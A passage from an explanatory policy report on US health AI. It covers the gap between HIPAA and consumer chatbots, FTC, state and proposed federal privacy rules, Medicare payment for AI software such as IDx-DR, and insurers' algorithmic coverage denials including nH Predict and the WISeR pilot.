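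HIPAA requires none of this. It doesn't cover ChatGPT Health because OpenAI is neither a covered entity nor a business associate when it runs the service, as JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* explains. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*, which also discusses Anthropic's Claude, takes the same view of direct-to-consumer health chatbots in general. Within days of launching ChatGPT Health, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, which Constellation Research's *OpenAI doubles down on health, targets providers and patients* describes as HIPAA-compliant. HIPAA therefore covers the driver's note if her doctor puts it into the hospital's version, but not if she puts it into ChatGPT Health herself.

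Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at EPIC, called it "dangerous" that medical records lose HIPAA's protection when patients share them with ChatGPT Health. The article that quotes her, which EPIC reposted as *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), adds that OpenAI can change its terms at any time. It also argues that OpenAI, unlike a hospital, faces no federal constraint on selling a diagnosis to an advertiser.

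The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects some of the health data that HIPAA doesn't cover. It can take action against a company for deceiving consumers if the company breaks its privacy promises. The FTC also has a Health Breach Notification Rule for personal health records outside HIPAA. The rule defines a breach to include a company sharing data without the user's authorization, as well as theft by hackers. In 2023 the FTC used it against GoodRx, a drug discount service that had passed users' health information to advertising platforms. The rule covers services that can draw health information from several sources. ChatGPT Health probably qualifies because it combines medical records with data from fitness apps, but an ordinary chatbot holding one pasted note may not.

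But the FTC's rule mainly requires companies to notify people. It doesn't set security standards like HIPAA's, and it doesn't stop a company from using data in ways the user agreed to in long terms of service.

State law can do more. Washington's My Health My Data Act protects health data that companies outside HIPAA collect, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Senator Cassidy Introduces Sweeping Health Privacy Bill*. A company needs the driver's consent to collect more than her request requires, and her signed authorization to sell it. She can have her data deleted and can sue over violations. In many other states she would have much weaker rights. (Whether the FDA regulates the chatbot as a medical device is a separate matter.)

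### Updates to HIPAA since the report

The task force said that HIPAA's regulations may need updating. HHS has since finished one update, which makes the consumer gap more important. The new Privacy Rule changes appeared on November 19, 2026 and take effect on January 19, 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that providers will have 15 days to give patients their records, down from 30, and must send them to personal health apps for free. Paula Stannard, director of the HHS Office for Civil Rights, said she was "convinced" that the rule would improve data sharing and care coordination, according to *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026). She may well be right, and patients have long struggled to get their own records. But the driver will also be able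 to move her whole file, not just one note, out of HIPAA's protection more quickly.

HHS has delayed the other update, an overhaul of the Security Rule that it proposed in January 2025. The proposal followed a steep rise between 2018 and 2023 in breaches affecting 500 or more people (Bourque, *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*, 2026). It would replace much of the current rule's flexibility with specific requirements, such as encryption and multifactor authentication. Organizations would also have to keep an inventory of the technology that handles patients' data, including AI tools. HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but now lists it as a "long-term action" with a projected date of July 2027 (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026).

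Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments. Many healthcare organizations and industry groups objected to the requirements, according to Medcurity's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed to July 2027*, and Alston & Bird (2025) called them "prescriptive" and "strict". Cost is a serious objection, since HHS itself estimated about $9 billion for the first year, and a rural hospital can't spread such costs the way a large chain can. Still, hospitals already have to assess the risks to patients' data, including the risks from AI tools, so the delay mostly spares them from having to do it in a particular way.

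### A Senate bill for data outside HIPAA

HHS can't bring consumer chatbots under HIPAA on its own, because Congress decided which organizations the law covers. The most advanced attempt to fill the gap is Cassidy's Health Information Privacy Reform Act. The Senate health committee approved it 22-0 on July 30, 2026, and it then awaited a vote in the full Senate, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026).

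The bill would give HHS 18 months to write privacy and security rules for companies outside HIPAA, including makers of health apps and wearables. These companies could collect and keep only the health data they reasonably need, and would need written authorization to sell it. The bill would also ban re-identification and require at least expert determination for de-identification, so safe harbor alone would no longer be enough.

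The bill would require HHS to write binding regulations on how the "minimum necessary" standard applies to AI models. Sahha's *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* points out that these would cover data used to "operate" a model as well as to train it, so they could limit how much of a patient's file a company gives a chatbot. They would also apply to protected health information, and therefore to hospitals. This could be the most important part of the bill for AI, but its effect depends almost entirely on what HHS writes. AI developers generally want more data than they can justify item by item, and a minimum necessary standard is meant to prevent that excess.

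The committee also removed two provisions that would have helped the driver directly. Before generating wellness data about users, companies would have had to tell them that HIPAA doesn't protect it and let them opt out. The other provision called for a study of paying patients for their data. Sahha, which sells health data software to app makers, notes that the warning would have added friction to sign-up.

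Alston & Bird expects resistance from digital health companies, advertising technology firms and app developers if the bill moves forward. The de-identification change is likely to draw particular complaint. Safe harbor gives an organization a fixed list and less legal risk, and without it a small developer or research group would have to pay for an expert's judgment. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a narrower proposal from June 2026 that would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems. The proposal would stop a chatbot company from selling the driver's note, but a ban on sales alone wouldn't stop the company from training its own models on it.

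## Medicare: paying for AI and limiting its use to deny care

A hospital can start using AI software as soon as the FDA authorizes it, but Medicare may pay nothing extra for it. Even if the service fits a benefit category and one of Medicare's regional claims contractors finds it reasonable and necessary, the doctor still needs a billing code with a set price.

Getting the code can take years. The American Medical Association, which runs the coding system, issues temporary codes for new services. It grants permanent codes, called Category I, only once many doctors provide the service and published studies support it. Makers can get stuck with a temporary code because doctors are slow to adopt a service that nobody reliably pays for. The FDA has cleared hundreds of radiology algorithms, but few have permanent codes, according to Hall (2026) in *The Reading Room Podcast*.

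### The case of IDx-DR

IDx-DR, an AI product that the House report cites, obtained both FDA authorization and Medicare payment. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a doctor reading the images. Its maker tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 with usable results, it flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87%) and correctly gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 who did not (90%).

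The FDA authorized IDx-DR in April 2018 through the De Novo route. Its permanent billing code, 92229, took effect in January 2021, and Medicare let its regional contractors set the price for the first year. Medicare set a national price in 2022, almost four years after authorization. CMS had no good way to price software that reads images itself, so it used the value of an existing service, contact lens adjustment. That came to about $45, and the payment is still around $40.

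Medicare pays hospitals about $1,000 when they use software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. Its payments for some other products differ partly because those products do different jobs, but much of the gap comes from the payment systems. Hospital outpatient departments and doctors' offices have separate price lists, and CMS sets the prices on each one differently.

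The best-known claims data show how little AI doctors were billing for. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) reports 67,306 U.S. claims for AI that assesses coronary artery disease and 15,097 for AI that detects diabetic eye disease from January 2018 to June 2023. No other use had more than 10,000 claims. These figures are now old, and they leave out AI that hospitals use without billing for it, which is probably most of the AI they use.

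### Does a tool that saves time need its own fee?

The task force thought Medicare's fees were a poor fit for time-saving AI because the fees depend on the doctor's time, how sick the patient is and the practice's expenses.

The physician fee formula shows how saving time could lower the fee:

Fee = (work + practice expense + malpractice insurance) × conversion factor

Medicare measures the three items in the brackets in relative value units and adjusts each for local costs. Work reflects the doctor's time and the difficulty of the service. The conversion factor, which turns units into dollars, is $33.40 for most doctors in 2026 and will fall to $32.63 in 2027, according to Kent's *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*.

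Suppose reading a certain scan is worth 1.0 unit of work, 0.4 of practice expense and 0.1 of malpractice insurance, in a place with average costs. The fee is 1.5 × $33.40, or $50.10. A radiologist needs ten minutes per scan. Software that costs $5 per scan cuts that to eight minutes, and there are always more scans waiting.

| | Fee per scan | Scans per hour | Hourly income after paying for software |
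|---|---|---|---|
| No software | $50.10 | 6 | $300.60 |
| Software, same fee | $50.10 | 7.5 | $338.25 |
| Software, after Medicare cuts work to 0.8 units | $43.42 | 7.5 | $288.15 |

At first the software pays for itself without a special fee. Once Medicare lowers the work units to match the shorter time the job takes, the radiologist would earn more without the software. The task force's argument therefore depends on how quickly Medicare revalues services. It has usually been slow, but in 2026 CMS began cutting work units by 2.5% for most services that it doesn't pay for by time, assuming that doctors become more efficient.

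The argument is weak for many tools. Medicare pays a hospital a largely fixed amount for each inpatient stay, so the hospital keeps the savings if software gets patients home sooner. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes a report by the data company MedScout, which says that hospitals also buy AI to cope with a shortage of radiologists. But the MedScout report also says that payment determines which imaging tools become widely used, so better capacity may not be enough reason to buy most of them. The House report says that many AI tools fit Medicare's existing categories.

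Separate payment can also mean paying twice. For example, existing codes may already cover finding lung nodules. The radiologist Lauren Nicola gives double payment as a key reason for CMS's reluctance to pay for software that helps find them (*Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT*, Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

The case for a separate fee is stronger when the buyer doesn't get the savings. A family doctor who buys IDx-DR may prevent a patient from going blind years later, but the doctor doesn't receive any of the money this saves to help pay for the camera. The doctor also can't bill for a physician's reading, because there isn't one.

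### A dedicated payment pathway

AdvaMed argues for a formal pathway on the grounds that makers can't plan around unpredictable payment, so patients wait longer for useful tools. Its chief executive, Scott Whitaker, called for "sensible, efficient" coverage and payment policies, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *AdvaMed applauds House Task Force on AI report*. The task force said there would be no "one size fits all" policy, according to TechNation.

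The Health Tech Investment Act, which Senators Mike Rounds (R-SD) and Martin Heinrich (D-NM) introduced in April 2025, would give the industry much of what it wants. It would place FDA-authorized AI services in special hospital outpatient payment groups for at least five years while CMS collected data on their costs. Neither chamber appears to have passed it.

One objection is cost. Running software on another patient costs its maker almost nothing, so a fee for each use rewards the maker and the hospital for running it as often as possible. Patients would share the expense, since those in traditional Medicare usually owe 20% of outpatient charges. FDA clearance rarely requires proof that a device improves patients' health, so automatic payment after clearance could commit Medicare to years of spending on tools with no proven benefit.

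In 2000 Congress told Medicare to pay extra for computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. By 2008 about three quarters of mammograms in Medicare used it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) then compared more than 600,000 mammograms and found no improvement in accuracy. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. The software cost the country more than $400 million a year. Newer AI has done much better in breast screening trials, so the earlier experience is mainly a warning against paying for software for years before anyone checks its benefit.

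### Medicare's payment rules for 2027

CMS has been moving toward a payment pathway without waiting for Congress. In July 2025 it asked how Medicare should pay for medical software, and a year later it proposed an interim policy, according to *The 2027 OPPS Proposed Rule* (Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026). *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* (Becker's) called the proposal the agency's first attempt at a standard payment structure for such tools.

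The proposal for hospital outpatient care creates a category of 36 billing codes called Software as a Medical Service. CMS would move 21 of these from ordinary payment groups into groups for new technology, at roughly their 2026 rates. It would also remove ten codes, for software that analyzes laboratory results, from the laboratory fee schedule. Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026) reports that CMS gave much the same reason as the task force: Medicare designed its outpatient payment systems for services that use material resources, but the value of software lies mostly in an algorithm that costs little to run again.

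CMS therefore acknowledged the problem but postponed a solution, treating 2027 as a transition while it works on a lasting payment method. Keeping the 2026 rates makes payment more predictable, which AdvaMed wants, but leaves open how much the software is worth. CMS issued the final outpatient rule in early November 2026, with a smaller general increase than it had proposed, according to *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026). The final rule may have changed details of the July software plan.

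Medicare has separate rules for hospital inpatients, which allow temporary add-on payments for costly new technology. Stroke software from Viz.ai qualified in 2020 for up to $1,040 per patient. In August 2026 Aidoc announced an add-on payment for a tool that checks body CT scans for a range of urgent problems, according to Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026). The tool runs on a foundation model, so Medicare already has a way to pay for at least one product of this kind.

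CMS is also testing payment for results. Its ACCESS model, a voluntary ten-year program that began in July 2026, pays organizations to manage conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression with the help of technology. They earn the full amount only if enough patients reach health targets. This avoids the problem in the fee formula because Medicare doesn't have to price the AI. An organization gets the same amount whether software or a nurse brings a patient's blood pressure down. Paying for results suits conditions that doctors can measure over months, but would be much harder to apply to software that looks for a rare cancer on a scan.

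Bettelheim (2026) points out in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that guaranteed payment could change how doctors deliver care as well as how much AI they use. The choice between paying per use and paying for results could therefore affect care as well as accounting. In a CMS announcement of the 2027 physician fees, the agency's administrator, Mehmet Oz, complained that fee-for-service medicine "rewarded volume over value". Paying a new fee each time software runs would add to that volume.

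### When insurers use the algorithm

Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed monthly amount for each member, so they keep what they don't spend on care. Some use algorithms to help decide what to cover. The best-known is nH Predict, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to estimate how long patients would need care in places such as nursing homes after leaving the hospital.

A 2023 CMS rule, which took effect for coverage in 2024, requires insurers to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and lets them add their own only where Medicare's are incomplete. Insurers must decide whether care is medically necessary based on the patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or other suitable health professional must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

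The rule lets insurers use algorithms. In February 2024 CMS explained that an insurer may use one to predict that a patient will need, say, 17 days in a nursing home, but can't stop paying on day 17 because of that prediction alone. It has to look at the patient's condition at that point. Insurers already had a duty to justify such decisions, and it applies whatever software they use.

Enforcement is harder because a reviewer who sees the algorithm's estimate first may simply agree with it, and the file will still show that a human made the decision. CMS proposed further safeguards for insurers' use of AI in late 2024 but left them out of the April 2025 final rule.

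### The 90% figure

The House report says about 90% of AI-driven denials were reversed when patients appealed. The number apparently comes from a lawsuit that the families of two dead patients filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. The complaint alleges that appeals overturned more than 90% of denials and that the nH Predict tool therefore has a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions.

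Even if the allegation is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The same complaint says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody has checked the other 9,980, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if they were all correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, which pushes the reversal rate up. But many people with strong cases are too ill or tired to appeal, so a low appeal rate doesn't show that the other denials were right. An appeal may also succeed because the doctor sends in records that the insurer hadn't seen.

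It is also normal for Medicare Advantage insurers to reverse a high share of appealed denials, with or without AI. KFF, a health policy research group, found that these insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of those denials and won, at least in part, 81.7% of the time.

Measuring the error rate requires reviewing a random sample of all denials. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services did this for one week of denials in June 2019 at 15 large insurers and found that 13% of the refused requests for prior authorization met Medicare's rules. That is far below 90%, but it is still a lot of patients. The study didn't separate decisions that involved AI from those that didn't.

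A 2024 Senate investigation offers better evidence against UnitedHealth than the 90% figure. It found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as the company automated more of the process. The timing gives regulators a reason to investigate whether automation caused the rise, but doesn't prove that it did.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims because Medicare law overrides them. The judge let two claims continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, and the case moved to the exchange of evidence. The judge did not rule on whether the 90% figure is accurate.

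### WISeR

Traditional Medicare has required much less prior authorization than private insurers. It began requiring it for some hospital outpatient services in 2020, and CMS's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) proposed adding eight codes for botulinum toxin injections. The WISeR pilot goes further by having technology companies review requests with AI. Democrats in Congress have tried to stop the pilot.

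WISeR began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and runs until the end of 2031. It covers services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, or of low value, including skin substitutes for wounds and steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can skip requesting approval in advance, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Licensed clinicians must make the final decision to refuse a request.

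The contractors earn a percentage of the savings. According to DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes this won't encourage them to deny care, because the agency will monitor denials and can cut a contractor's payments or remove it from the program. These safeguards depend on CMS catching wrongful denials, which otherwise save Medicare as much money as correct ones.

Early reports describe delays, denials and harm to patients. The University of Washington's medical system said in April 2026 that answers were taking an average of 15 to 20 days, up from one day for urgent requests and three for standard ones. Almost 100 of its patients were waiting for spinal injections, according to the office of Senator Cantwell, a critic of the pilot. The digital rights group EFF sued for CMS's records and released about 1,000 pages, which it says show widespread delays, denials and reports of patient harm.

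These reports have the same kind of weakness as the 90% figure, because hospitals complain about the requests that go badly. They are strong evidence that the pilot had serious problems in some places, but they can't show how often its contractors wrongly refuse care. The delays are easier to judge, because a two-week wait for an urgent answer is a failure even if the answer is right.

Savings will also be hard to interpret. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes dominate the spending WISeR covers, and projected a modest effect in the first year. CMS sharply cut what it pays for many skin substitutes in January 2026, the month the pilot began, so spending on them would probably have fallen without AI. A fair evaluation would therefore need to compare the six states with others. It would also need independent doctors to review a random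 sample of the denials.
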